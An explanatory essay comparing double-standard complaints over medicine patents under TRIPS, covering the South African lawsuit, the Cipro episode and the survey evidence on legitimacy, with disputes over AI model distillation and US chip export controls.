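# How perceived double standards shaped intellectual property enforcement in medicines and could shape AI

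## Background: the rules in dispute and what counts as a double standard

A double standard is a rule that someone applies to others but does not follow. Critics have made this accusation about two sets of rules on copying, some thirty years apart. In the 1990s, rich countries led by the United States made patents on medicines a condition of membership in the World Trade Organization (WTO), where governments agree on the rules of international trade. Poorer countries and health campaigners replied that several of those rich countries had refused to patent medicines while their own industries were growing. The complaint helped produce the 2001 Doha Declaration, in which trade ministers set out how patent rules apply to public health. American rules on artificial intelligence (AI) now draw a similar complaint. AI companies forbid rivals to copy their models, and the US government restricts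 sales of advanced chips abroad. Critics answer that those companies built their models from other people's writing without asking.

The rules for medicines and the rules for AI work quite differently, and how far the experience with medicines applies to AI depends largely on those differences.

### Patents and cheap copies

A patent lets its owner stop anyone else from making, using, selling or importing an invention for a limited time. In exchange, the inventor has to publish how the invention works. A patent does not give its owner permission to sell the invention, and a new drug still has to pass testing and approval, as the WTO notes in its public fact sheet *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006). A patent also applies only in the territory where it was granted, a limit that Igbokwe and Tosato include in their definition in *Access to Medicines and Pharmaceutical Patents*. A company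 with a patent in the United States but none in India cannot use patent law against an Indian factory that sells to Indian patients.

Medicines depend on patents more than most products because so much of their cost comes before the first sale. A company has to find a molecule that works, run trials to show that it is safe and effective, and pay for all the candidates that fail along the way. What it has at the end is mostly information: this molecule, at this dose, for this disease. A competent chemist who has that information can often make the tablet for little more than the cost of ingredients and a factory, and the patent itself publishes a good part of the recipe. Regulators commonly let the copier skip the big trials too, and ask only for proof that the copy delivers the same drug into the body. (Vaccines are harder, since much of the skill in making them never appears in a patent.)

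A generic is a copy of a medicine made by a company other than the originator. It is not a counterfeit, and it is legal wherever the patent has expired, no patent was ever taken out, or the maker has a licence. The patent owner usually grants that licence by contract, but a government can also grant one over the owner's objection, which is called a compulsory licence.

### What TRIPS required, and when

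Until the 1990s each country could decide whether to grant patents on medicines, because the main treaty, the Paris Convention of 1883, left the choice open. Igbokwe and Tosato describe how widely national rules varied. The United States patented both drugs and the processes for making them. Canada, France and the United Kingdom also patented both, but used compulsory licences to let rival manufacturers make the drugs. Argentina, Austria, Egypt, Greece, India, Spain and Turkey patented only the process, so a competitor could sell the same drug if it made it by a different process. Brazil and Ecuador barred both kinds of patent.

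The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) ended most of this variety. Governments signed it in 1994 as part of the package that founded the WTO. Every member must now offer patents in all fields of technology, on both products and processes, for at least 20 years from the filing date. Çapar, in *(Il)legitimacy of international intellectual property regime?*, describes a bargain in which poorer countries gained access to rich countries' markets in return for meeting a global minimum standard of intellectual property protection.

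The agreement left governments some exceptions and choices, which trade lawyers call flexibilities. A country may let generic makers seek marketing approval before a patent expires, so that they can start selling the day after; a WTO panel upheld Canada's version of this in 2000. A country may also grant compulsory licences, and the agreement has no closed list of permitted reasons, but it does set conditions. Whoever wants the licence must normally have tried to get a voluntary one first (except in an emergency or for public non-commercial use), the patent owner must receive adequate payment, and most of the output must go to the home market. The WTO's published text also includes a condition that bears on AI, though not on medicines. Governments may license semiconductor technology this way only for public non-commercial use or to correct anti-competitive behaviour.

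Poorer countries had longer to comply with TRIPS. The World Health Organization's *Globalization, TRIPS and access to pharmaceuticals* gives 1996 as the deadline for developed countries, 2000 for developing countries as a general rule, and 2005 for developing countries that had not previously patented products such as medicines. Countries using the 2005 date had to accept patent applications from 1995 onwards and hold them in a queue, which negotiators called the mailbox. Thirteen members, including India, Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, told the WTO they had set one up. The general deadline for the least developed countries is 1 July 2034, according to the UN's *WTO members agree to extend TRIPS transition period for LDCs* (2021). These countries also have a separate exemption for medicines until 1 January 2033, which UNAIDS welcomed in *Extended TRIPS transition period for pharmaceutical products*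 (2015) while regretting that it was not indefinite.

### WTO disputes and American pressure

A government that thinks another member is breaking TRIPS can bring a case at the WTO, following the same steps as in a dispute over steel or soybeans. Brazil is now in the early steps of a case about tariffs. It held consultations with the United States on 25 September 2026, which did not settle the dispute, and on 24 November it asked for a panel, a small group of experts who hear the case. The United States objected, as the WTO reported in *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). Such an objection only delays the panel. When the complainant asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member agrees to drop it. After the panel rules, the loser may appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven. If the loser still changes nothing,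 the winner may ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs.

In practice, the Appellate Body has no members, because the United States has blocked every appointment for years on the ground that the body invented obligations nobody had agreed to. In November 2026 a proposal from 132 members to fill the seats failed for the 102nd time. The EU's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* dates the loss of guaranteed binding rulings to 11 December 2019. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the case by appealing, because there is no one to hear the appeal. The United States did so itself in February 2026 over a ruling on its own tax credits, as Kanth reported in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026).

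The tariffs Brazil is fighting come from Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974. This law lets the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices that it considers unreasonable or discriminatory and harmful to American commerce, and respond with tariffs or other restrictions. American officials open the case, decide it and choose the penalty. The United States imposed an extra 25 per cent tariff on most Brazilian goods, and another 12.5 per cent after a second investigation, into forced labour.

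Special 301 is the yearly review that applies this threat to intellectual property. USTR reviews US trading partners and places those it is unhappy with on one of three lists. The Watch List is the mildest. The Priority Watch List brings more diplomatic attention, and a country named a Priority Foreign Country can face a Section 301 investigation. In April 2026 USTR (2026) reviewed more than 100 partners and listed 26. China, India and Indonesia were among the six on the Priority Watch List, and Vietnam was the only Priority Foreign Country. USTR opened an investigation of Vietnam on 29 May and in November extended it to February 2027, according to The Nation Thailand's *US extends Vietnam intellectual property inquiry to February 2027* (2026). The review's standard is "adequate and effective" protection as Washington judges it, and American law allows a finding against a country that has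 met all its obligations under the 1994 TRIPS agreement.

### Copying an AI model, and cutting off access to one

Distillation is the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Suppose a start-up has a small model that is bad at arithmetic. It writes several thousand problems, such as how long a journey takes if the train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. It sends each problem to a large commercial model, the teacher, and stores the reply, which in this case is "two hours to 16:10, another 35 minutes to 16:45, so 2 hours 35 minutes". Then it trains its own model, the student, on the problems and answers, adjusting the student's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until its answers resemble the teacher's. The start-up never sees the teacher's parameters. If this goes well, the student can solve problems the teacher was never given. *What Does It Mean to Break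 a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that worked reasoning is especially useful training material because the student learns how to break a problem down as well as what to answer.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation, which the teacher model's owner forbids or tries to block. The prohibition is in the owner's terms of service, the contract a customer accepts when opening an account. The American company Anthropic accuses several Chinese laboratories of unauthorised distillation on an industrial scale.

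That contract gives weaker protection than a patent. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law*, an article from Monash University, finds most of the alternatives inadequate too. Copyright protects human authorship, which a model's answers lack. Trade secret law covers hidden parameters but does not generally stop people from studying what a company shows its customers. A patent might cover a training method, but the company would have to publish the method. These conclusions rest mainly on American cases, and the law is not settled. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the company has to prove who was behind which account. Providers therefore rely on technical measures. They cap the number of queries, look for accounts that act in concert, put statistical watermarks in the text, and in some cases show customers only a summary of the model's reasoning.

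None of this helps with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The developer has no account to close and cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded.

Governments can also use export controls, which require suppliers to get a licence before providing listed goods, software or services to foreigners. The United States applies these controls to advanced AI chips. However, a laboratory that cannot buy the best chips may still use distillation, collecting the answers of a model that someone else trained on them. Monash Lens suggests that this moves the question from private law to public law, because distillation starts to look like a way around the controls.

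### Obeying a rule and believing in it

Compliance is behaviour that matches a rule, whatever the motive. Enforcement is making others comply, through courts, sanctions, trade pressure or technical barriers. Legitimacy, in the sense relevant to complaints about hypocrisy, is the belief among those subject to a rule that they ought to obey it, regardless of any penalty. Philosophers also use the word for whether an authority is in fact justified, which is a separate question because people can widely despise a fair rule or respect an unfair one. Çapar distinguishes the two senses but notes that they are related, since an authority that people accept tends to work better.

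A complaint of double standards could often be true, and everyone could believe it, without changing what anybody does. A government may pass a patent law it considers unjust because it wants to sell textiles to Europe. An AI laboratory stops distilling a provider's models once the provider locks it out, whatever the laboratory's engineers think of the terms of service.

### Three kinds of double standard

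The charge of a double standard is historical when the enforcer once did not follow the rule it now upholds. Spain, Greece and Austria long refused to grant patents on drug products but now belong to the European Union, which defends such patents abroad. The historical charge is weaker against the United States, at least for medicines, because Americans had long patented both drugs and processes. An AI developer would face the historical charge if it had trained its early models on pirated books, had since started paying authors, and now forbade others to train on its outputs.

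A concurrent double standard is one where the enforcer currently breaks the rule it enforces. American law lets the federal government use patents without the owner's consent, yet American officials have pressed other governments not to license medicines that way. In AI, the US Trade Representative favours legal frameworks "that ensure copyrights are respected" in its 2026 Special 301 report, as quoted in Piracy Monitor's *USTR 2026 Special 301 report details IPR concerns* (2026). Meanwhile, American developers argue in court that they may train on copyrighted work without a licence. The government and these companies are different parties, but critics tend to treat them as one.

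Enforcement can also be selective, punishing some offenders and sparing others. In medicines, the complaint is that Washington threatens poor countries over conduct it tolerates in rich ones. The lists give this mixed support. The EU joined the Watch List in 2026, partly because its new pharmaceutical legislation weakens protection, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Special 301 Report* (2026), but Vietnam faces an investigation. That difference is weak evidence of a double standard unless the EU and Vietnam did comparable things. An AI company would face the same complaint if it closed Chinese accounts for distilling its models but let American start-ups do the same.

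### Who has to carry out the rule

Enforcement of medicine patents depended on the countries that were complaining. A patent holds only in the territory that granted it, and TRIPS requires each member to give its own courts the power to order a copier to stop, award damages and have infringing goods destroyed. It does not require members to set up special courts or spend any particular amount on enforcement. A company that wanted to stop a generic in Brazil needed a Brazilian statute, a Brazilian patent and a Brazilian judge. Outside pressure through Special 301 worked only if it got the foreign government to act. A health minister who thought the arrangement hypocritical therefore had options, including a compulsory licence.

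Access to AI can be cut off from outside the user's country. A provider in California can close an account, or an official in Washington can refuse a licence for a shipment of chips, without the agreement of a court in Beijing or Nairobi. The account would stay closed even if everyone outside the United States accepted the complaint of a double standard.

This difference is probably the biggest obstacle to applying the lessons from medicines to AI, but it is not absolute. Laboratories can query a model through intermediaries, chips pass through third countries whose customs officers may not inspect them closely, and nobody can cut off access to open-weight models once they are released. Drug companies, meanwhile, could always withhold unpublished manufacturing know-how. If the difference matters as much as it seems to, complaints of double standards should have little effect where the enforcer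 can cut off access alone, and much more where it needs others' help.

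## How a complaint of double standards can weaken a rule

A complaint of double standards can make other people less willing to help an enforcer that cannot act alone. In a hypothetical case, the United States threatens a middle-income country with a tariff unless it stops licensing copies of a patented cancer drug. The country's health minister replies that American agencies use patents without the owner's consent whenever it suits them.

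When the United States presses a country to enforce a drug patent, a minister there may reply that the demand is hypocritical. Judges and customs officers in the minister's country who agree may then apply the patent law slowly, or only when somebody is watching. Americans who doubt their government's right to complain may also be unwilling to bear the cost of a tariff, which falls on importers and their customers. Another country might keep selling the ingredients for the drug, or decline to join the pressure. If enough governments come to think the rule is unfair or unclear, they may negotiate an exception that permits what the minister is doing.

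A complaint of double standards can weaken a rule through the accused party, the enforcer's own public and firms, third countries, or the text of the rule. One of these channels can work while the others do not. For example, a minister who does not care about American hypocrisy can still use the argument to win over American voters.

### The accused comply less willingly

Hurd (1999), in *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, distinguished three reasons for obeying a rule: fear of punishment, a calculation that obeying is in one's interest, and a belief that one ought to obey. All three produce the same behaviour, but they require different amounts of work from the enforcer. A system based on fear needs a great deal of surveillance, and people break its rules when they are not being watched. People who obey out of self-interest keep checking whether obeying still benefits them.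 People who believe in a rule have mostly stopped checking, and they obey out of habit unless they deliberately decide to break it. If Hurd is right, a complaint that destroys belief in a rule need not produce open defiance, but the enforcer may have to watch more closely and threaten more often to get the same result.

The international lawyer Thomas Franck offered a reason why a double standard would weaken a rule. In *Legitimacy in the International System*, Franck (1988) asked why states mostly follow international rules when there is so little force behind them. He argued that states feel a pull to comply with a rule when they see it as the product of a proper process, and that the strength of the pull depends on four properties: the rule is clearly worded; it has outward signs of authority, such as ceremony or a long pedigree; it fits within a hierarchy of more basic rules about law-making;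 and it is coherent, meaning that like cases are treated alike. A double standard damages coherence. Unequal treatment does not always do so, because a principle may justify it. For example, few people would call it hypocritical that TRIPS gave poor countries later deadlines than rich ones.

Both of these writers were concerned with states, whereas the psychologist Tom Tyler studied individuals. In a survey of Chicago residents, published in 1990, he found that people's sense of the law's legitimacy predicted whether they obeyed it more accurately than their fear of getting caught did. In a 1997 article on intellectual property, Tyler argued that threats do little to stop people copying software at home, because they run almost no risk of detection and many of them do not think it is wrong. The argument applies poorly to a generic drug factory, which is hard to hide because it is large and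 has to apply for marketing approval. It may apply better to distillation, since a laboratory can make its queries harder to detect by spreading them over many accounts.

Some of the best evidence on how people react when their country is under pressure comes from China during the trade war. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (Steinberg and Tan, 2022) reports three online survey experiments run there in April 2019, July and August 2019, and spring 2021, with about 3,000 people each. Respondents said on a scale from 0 to 10 whether China should raise or lower its trade barriers, with higher numbers meaning lower barriers. Some first read a sentence saying that the United States had raised trade barriers on many foreign imports that year. In the first experiment, that sentence cut average support for open trade by about two-thirds of a point, from 6.6, and doubled the share who wanted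 more protection, from 13 to 26 per cent. The later experiments found drops of 0.7 and 0.9 points. Questions about technology cooperation with foreign firms gave similar results, as did an experiment in Argentina with 1,216 people, where news of American tariffs on Argentine goods cut support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

A desire to retaliate against the United States explained only about 9 per cent of the effect in the 2021 survey. Steinberg and Tan acknowledge that the order of the questions may have led them to underestimate this share, but they put it below 40 per cent at most. The rest of the effect seems to come from people turning against open trade in general. Steinberg and Tan call this generalised reciprocity, meaning that people whom one party has treated badly become less cooperative with everybody. If patents work the same way, a country that resents American pressure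 might also become less willing to respect European patents.

The same experiments also bear on selective enforcement. Telling respondents that Washington had singled out China did not have a significantly greater effect than telling them it had targeted all its main trading partners. When respondents also read that countries raising their own tariffs in response would violate WTO rules, support for open trade recovered by 0.4 points, more than half of what it had lost. People can evidently still respect a rule to some extent when they know someone else is breaking it.

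But none of this isolates the effect of hypocrisy. The sentence about tariffs did not mention that the United States had spent decades urging free trade on others, and people may resent a tariff simply because of the harm it does.

### The enforcer's own public stops backing punishment

A dominant state needs less force if others accept its leadership as rightful. Martha Finnemore, a political scientist, argued in a 2009 article on American power that gaining this acceptance also constrains the state. It has to proclaim principles and work through institutions, and its critics can then hold it to them. Finnemore thought governments cannot avoid some hypocrisy when their ideals and interests conflict, and that other countries often let it pass. But she argued that unrestrained hypocrisy depletes the respect that lets a state exercise power with less force.

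The enforcer's own citizens can lose that respect too. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) tested whether Americans become less willing to punish a foreign government when it points to America's own conduct. In August and September 2021 they showed 2,452 American adults two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign government secretly gives 60 million dollars to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, it holds refugees in overcrowded and violent detention centres and plans to deport them all, including children who arrived alone. The government was Russia, Turkey or Germany, chosen at random. In both stories the United States condemns the government and promises to punish it. The government then either declines to comment, denies the charge, or accuses Washington of double standards.

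The counter-accusation came in three versions. The first cited similar recent American conduct, such as interference in at least 23 elections since 2000 or the treatment of migrants at the Mexican border. The second cited similar but older conduct, such as election interference between 1946 and 1959 or the wartime camps for Japanese Americans. The third cited an unrelated issue, American torture of terrorism suspects. The table shows the effect of each in percentage points, compared with no comment.

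| American misdeed cited | Approval of US behaviour | Support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | down 18 | down 10 |
| Similar but long past | down 13 | down 9 |
| Unrelated | down 7 | no significant change |

A double standard is concurrent if the government's own misdeeds are recent and historical if they are old. Accusations of a historical double standard lowered Americans' approval of their government less than accusations of a concurrent one, but they reduced support for sanctions almost as much. This is relevant to medicines because much of the complaint there concerned what rich countries had done decades earlier.

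The accuser's identity made little difference, with approval falling by 21 points when it was Russia and 22 when it was Germany. Turkey's accusations had a smaller effect in the refugee story, perhaps because respondents already knew of its role in the Syrian refugee crisis. Respondents' other answers suggest that they mostly came to doubt their own government's motives. Chow and Levin estimate that nearly a third of the fall in approval came from doubts that the American criticism was sincere, 12 per cent from doubts that the United States was the right country to police such conduct, and only 5 per cent from a feeling that the two countries were morally equivalent.

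In January 2022 Chow and Levin repeated the test with 3,200 people and added American replies to the charge of double standards. On election interference, no reply made a significant difference, whether American officials dismissed the charge as a distraction, said they had reviewed their policies, or claimed that their own interference had protected democracy. On refugees, citing the millions the United States had resettled restored 8 points of approval, and conceding the problem while describing improvements restored 11.

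These numbers are probably inflated because every counter-accusation came with a note that independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. In a real dispute over patents or distillation, people can challenge both the facts and the comparison, and most Americans never hear the accusation.

The experiment also leaves out firms, which matter in intellectual property because officials often act on their complaints. A drug company that has asked the US government for help can withdraw the request if the publicity hurts it more than the lost sales, even if most voters still support the tariff.

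### Third countries withhold their help

Hurd suggests that one sign of an institution's legitimacy is whether other powerful actors come to its aid when it is under threat. An accused government therefore has reason to try to win over bystanders. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) sort such governments' defences into three kinds. In a denial, the government disputes the facts. In a validity challenge, it argues that the rule, or the institution behind it, does not deserve obedience. In an applicability challenge, it accepts the rule in general but argues that special circumstances excuse this case.

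Complaints of double standards are often validity challenges. One of Morse and Pratt's examples is President Museveni of Uganda, who called the International Criminal Court "a bunch of useless people" biased against African nations.

In September 2024 Morse and Pratt tested all three defences on about 2,800 Americans. Respondents read that an unnamed foreign government had reportedly invaded its neighbour, and in a separate story that it had jailed members of opposition groups. In the invasion story, the government blamed separatists, called the traditional limits on military force obsolete, or said it had to defend itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Respondents then rated four penalties, ranging from publicly demanding that the government stop to giving the victims material support, and Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into a single measure of willingness to punish.

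Denials lowered that measure by 0.16, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary). Pleading special circumstances lowered it by 0.28. Attacking the rule had no statistically significant effect. When a United Nations expert body rebutted the government, denials no longer helped it, but pleading special circumstances kept part of its effect.

Morse and Pratt then put the same stories to officials they found on LinkedIn, mostly in foreign and defence ministries. The 285 who completed the survey, more than half of them American, showed the same overall pattern. Officials from richer countries responded strongly to special circumstances, while those from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria responded to denials instead. The sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

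The experiment suggests that the health minister would persuade fewer bystanders with "patents are a rich country's racket" than with "we have an epidemic, and the treaty allows for emergencies". This inference is uncertain, because the experiment tested the charge that the rule had become obsolete, which is a different charge from hypocrisy. Morse and Pratt also expect direct attacks to work better where audiences are only weakly committed to a law, and most people feel less strongly about patents than about invasions.

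Attacking the rule had little effect here, although accusing the United States of hypocrisy had a large one in Chow and Levin's experiment. The results are consistent if a charge of hypocrisy mainly discredits the country enforcing the rule. Someone can still believe that election interference is wrong without wanting the United States to punish it. If so, an enforcer with a poor record might do better to let a more credible party bring the case.

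### Governments rewrite the rule

A complaint of double standards can also lead to a new text that clarifies the rule. Franck argues that vague wording weakens a rule, and these complaints tend to expose vagueness. If American officials read an exception broadly for themselves and narrowly for other countries, those countries have good reason to ask for a written statement of what the exception allows.

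A change in a rule can raise compliance even if nobody changes what they do. Scholars disagree about whether the rule becomes weaker. Morse and Pratt cite several who think that arguments over special circumstances strengthen a law, because anyone who claims an exception concedes that the law normally applies. Morse and Pratt add that enough exceptions could make the law unrecognisable.

We can learn little about this channel from experiments, and it depends heavily on the others. The WTO works by consensus, so an accused government cannot rewrite TRIPS unless the enforcer agrees. The enforcer has little reason to agree unless its public, companies or allies have tired of the dispute. An enforcer that dislikes the new text can also pursue its demands outside the WTO. Çapar describes how, from about the mid-2000s, stricter rules on intellectual property spread through bilateral and regional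 trade and investment agreements.

### The view that interest and power explain compliance

Many scholars of international relations would consider complaints of double standards a minor factor, because they think states obey rules when it serves them or when someone stronger makes them. An essay at E-International Relations lists the usual mechanisms of compliance as coincidence, cooperation, coercion and consent. Coincidence means that a state would have done the same thing without the rule.

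On this account, the health minister decides by comparing what the country would gain and lose. A government with many sick citizens and a capable generic industry gains from overriding patents, and a government that sells a lot of clothing to the United States loses from a tariff. Anyone who knows the two amounts can predict what the government will do without knowing what it thinks of American history. The charge of hypocrisy is a pretext. A government loses nothing by making it, and it sounds better than saying that the drug is too expensive.

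Morse and Pratt summarise a school of thought which holds that powerful countries write laws that suit them and break them once their interests change. Yet Hurd quotes with approval a well-known judgement that almost all nations keep almost all their legal obligations almost all of the time. If double standards are so common and compliance is nearly universal, double standards can hardly be doing much damage to compliance.

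Even conduct that looks principled usually has some interest behind it. Franck gives an example from 1987, when the State Department opposed a bill that would have let American courts try some foreign diplomats for violent crimes. The department said that the bill would breach the United States' international obligations. It also said that the bill would harm American interests abroad and invite other countries to do something worse in return. Anyone who doubts that states care about legitimacy can quote the second statement, even though the first supports the view that they do.

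Self-interest is a strong explanation for why the accused party behaves as it does. It is a weaker objection to the other ways a complaint can weaken a rule, because an insincere complaint can still persuade the people who hear it. Russia presumably does not bring up American misdeeds out of concern for refugees, but in Chow and Levin's experiment its accusations lowered support for sanctions by 12 points. If a complaint turns American voters against a tariff, the penalty becomes less likely, and a health minister acting purely out of self-interest has less reason not to license a drug.

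Hurd also objects to treating fear as the default explanation for why governments obey rules. It is difficult to show that a government obeyed a rule because it believed in it, but it is just as difficult to show that it obeyed out of fear.

### What evidence would tell the two views apart

Counting how often states comply with a rule does not show why they comply, since fear, self-interest and belief in the rule all lead to the same conduct. Hurd considers several other kinds of evidence, including the reasons leaders give for obeying and their excuses for disobeying, and concludes that each can be interpreted in more than one way. Leaders may give these reasons and excuses to look like good citizens or hard bargainers.

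The most useful cases would be those where the enforcer's own conduct changes and little else does. Suppose an enforcer suddenly breaks its own rule, while the penalties, the price of the drug and the number of patients stay the same. If only interest and fear matter, other governments should comply as much as before. The anthrax scare of 2001, when American officials threatened to override the patent on an antibiotic, comes fairly close to such a test, although much else changed that autumn. An equally useful case would be an enforcer that starts following its own rule and keeps the same penalties. If belief matters, compliance should then improve where nobody is checking.

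A complaint of double standards is more likely to be sincere if governments with nothing to gain support it. A country with no generic industry and no prospect of cheaper drugs has no obvious selfish reason to side with the accused party, particularly if doing so annoys the United States. A complaint is also more likely to be sincere if a government keeps making it after winning a discount, since a government using it as a pretext should have dropped it by then.

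Survey experiments cannot replace such cases. Respondents read about an imaginary dispute and answer within minutes, their answers have no consequences for them, and a shift of 10 points may be gone a week later. The disputes were also dramatic. Morse and Pratt limit their theory to prominent accusations because public attitudes are most likely to affect foreign policy when an accusation is prominent. Arguments over patents and chip licences seldom get that kind of attention and are mostly handled by trade officials and company lawyers. Chow and Levin also wanted to survey American political elites but lacked the resources, as they explained in *6+1 Questions* (2024), an interview on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva. The officials who answered Morse and Pratt are the nearest substitute, but they were little more than 1% of those contacted.

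Public opinion may still influence a government's decisions. In 2018 China's government asked for the public's views on how to respond to American tariff threats, and later defended its retaliation by saying that the public supported it. Steinberg and Tan take this as a sign that opinion has at least some influence on Beijing, but a government that had already made up its mind would also say that the public supported it.

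## Why the complaint about drug patents was believed

The complaint about drug patents reached the general public because it arose during an epidemic. In 2001 about 25 million Africans had HIV. Antiretrovirals, which suppress the virus, had already cut deaths sharply in rich countries. Yet only about 10,000 Africans were taking them in combination, according to LawNet, a Sri Lankan legal information service. In South Africa alone, 400,000 people had died of AIDS-related illnesses since 1997, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Patents, profits, and AIDS care*.

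Forman (2008), in *“Rights” and wrongs*, recalls that treatment cost about $15,000 a year and that the World Health Organization's official position was that poor countries had better uses for the money. Indian companies could make generic versions for far less. *Three Ways of Looking at a Blackbird* (Soave, 2016) puts the yearly cost in the early 2000s at under $200 for generics in India and over $12,000 for patented drugs in the United States. This exaggerates the gap African buyers faced by the end of 2001, because drug companies had cut their African prices that spring. In MSF's *Patents do matter in Africa, according to NGOs*, aid groups treating people with AIDS put generics at as little as $30 a month and patented drugs at three times as much.

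### Rich countries adopted drug patents late

Most rich countries refused to patent medicines until they had drug industries of their own. *Rethinking the Pharmaceutical Knowledge-Economy* (Odeh, 2024) gives the dates in the table below. Other histories differ by a few years for some countries (West Germany's date is often given as 1968) but show the same overall pattern.

| When patents on drug products began | Countries |
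|---|---|
| By 1960 | United Kingdom, United States |
| Early 1970s | West Germany |
| 1976 | Japan |
| Late 1970s | Belgium, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland |
| 1980s | Austria, Canada, Denmark |
| Early 1990s | Australia, Greece, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Portugal, Spain |
| 1995 | Finland |

Some of these countries had built their industries partly by copying. Italian companies copied foreign drugs until 1978. Switzerland had no patent law until 1887, and its first one left out medicines, chemicals and textile dyes. Germany's law of 1877 allowed patents on the process for making a drug but not on the drug itself. Even in the United States, where patents on medicines were legal, most nineteenth-century doctors and drug makers thought them unethical. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and Columbia had formal policies against them. American companies began to embrace drug patents only around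 the First World War.

Odeh argues that by the time these countries accepted drug patents, their industries had largely matured. India could make a good case that its industry was developing in the same way. Its 1970 patent law excluded drug products, much as Italy's had, and by the 1990s its generic makers were offering some of the lowest prices in the world. But Italy and Switzerland had faced no immediate foreign sanctions for copying, whereas a treaty required India to grant drug patents by 2005.

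The United States had its own history of copying, though not mainly in medicines. For decades, until 1836, it barred foreigners from taking out patents. It then charged them about ten times what Americans paid, and the British even more, and kept discriminating until 1861. According to a 1986 study for Congress, the young country had "refused to respect international intellectual property rights" because it wanted free use of foreign works.

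This history was awkward for some of the governments defending patents. In September 2001, 60 developing countries proposed a declaration that nothing in TRIPS should prevent governments from protecting public health. According to MSF, the United States, Switzerland, Japan and Canada opposed it. By then, Japan had allowed drug patents for only 25 years, and Switzerland and Canada for less time.

Still, a country may change its mind about a rule for good reasons, and Switzerland's past copying of dyes does not show that drug patents are a bad idea. Switzerland's history is also a poor parallel for Africa. Most African countries had offered patents on medicines for many years, and few had a generic industry trying to catch up with Basel's drug companies. These countries wanted to buy copies made elsewhere.

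### The lawsuit against South Africa

In 1997 South Africa passed a law, usually called the Medicines Act, to make drugs cheaper. It allowed parallel importing, which means buying a company's own patented drug in a country where the company sells it for less and bringing it home. Some read the law's broad wording as also permitting copies of patented drugs.

About 40 drug companies (sources give 39 to 42) sued in 1998 to stop the law. They argued that it breached TRIPS and the property protections in South Africa's constitution, and would weaken the incentive to develop new medicines. The government denied this, but agreed not to use the law until the courts had ruled. The companies therefore kept the law out of use for about three years without winning anything in court.

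The United States put trade pressure on South Africa at the same time. The pressure looked selective because TRIPS permits parallel imports, and because rich countries such as Canada had long licensed copies of patented drugs themselves. Oxfam's 2001 campaign paper *Patent Injustice* complained that Washington was threatening many developing countries over laws that allowed low-cost copies, and accused European governments of silently going along.

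Drug companies applied pressure elsewhere in Africa too. Oxfam calculated that importing the drug fluconazole from Thailand could have cut the yearly cost of treating a form of meningitis common in people with AIDS in Kenya from over $3,000 to $104. But Pfizer, which owned the patent, worked to stop such imports. In Ghana and Uganda, GlaxoSmithKline challenged importers of a copied HIV drug that cost half as much as its own.

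The American government gave up before the companies did. It withdrew its trade pressure after AIDS activists embarrassed Vice President Al Gore during his presidential campaign. The withdrawal came in September 1999 by some accounts and in 2000 by Forman's.

Neither side's court papers contained much about HIV until the spring of 2001, when a South African campaign group joined the case on the government's side. It submitted evidence disputing the companies' figures on research costs and testimony from poor people who could not buy the drugs. Protesters demonstrated in 30 cities on the day the hearing began. The European Union and the Netherlands passed resolutions asking the companies to drop the case, and France and Germany followed. The companies withdrew on 19 April 2001, after what *In the high court of South Africa, case no. 4138/98* (2002) calls "an avalanche of negative publicity".

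Forman thinks the companies realised that the damage to their reputations would harm them more than the law could. If so, they acted out of self-interest, and public disapproval worked by changing what was in their interest.

The companies also had a commercial reason to choose South Africa. It accounted for half of the African market for medicines, and patents there covered 13 of the 15 main HIV drugs. A company that cared only about revenue would have sued South Africa before Malawi. This suggests that the companies were choosing their most valuable market, though it does not make the American threats any more even-handed.

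### Ciprofloxacin and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and politicians. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* reports 22 cases between 2 October and 20 November, half of them the more dangerous inhaled form. Five people died. Demand was highest for the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, which the German company Bayer sold as Cipro, although older, cheaper ones also worked.

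Canada acted first, announcing on 18 October, six months after the South African case collapsed, that it had overridden Bayer's patent and ordered a million tablets from the Canadian generic maker Apotex, according to *Canada Overrides Patent for Cipro to Treat Anthrax* (Harmon and Pear, 2001). Bayer charged the Canadian government about $1.25 a tablet, about 63 cents more than Apotex. None of the suspicious powders found in Canada had tested positive for anthrax, but the government wanted enough antibiotics to treat 100,000 people. Bayer said it could supply them. Apotex's president, who maintained that the company's process did not infringe the patent, doubted that Bayer would sue immediately because a lawsuit would be "a public relations nightmare".

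Canada's decision looked worse a week later, when the health minister, Allan Rock, appeared before a parliamentary committee. Citing affidavits from his own department, the opposition member Diane Ablonczy said officials had ordered 900,000 tablets from Apotex on 16 October without asking whether Bayer could provide them (House of Commons of Canada, *HEAL Committee Meeting*, 2001). The same day, she said, they asked Bayer for 400,000 tablets by the following day, and Bayer supplied them. Rock replied that the officials had acted in good faith. By then Canada had backed down, promising to buy only from Bayer while the patent lasted and to pay Apotex for 900,000 tablets that Apotex would never make, according to BioCentury's *Canada reverses course on Cipro*.

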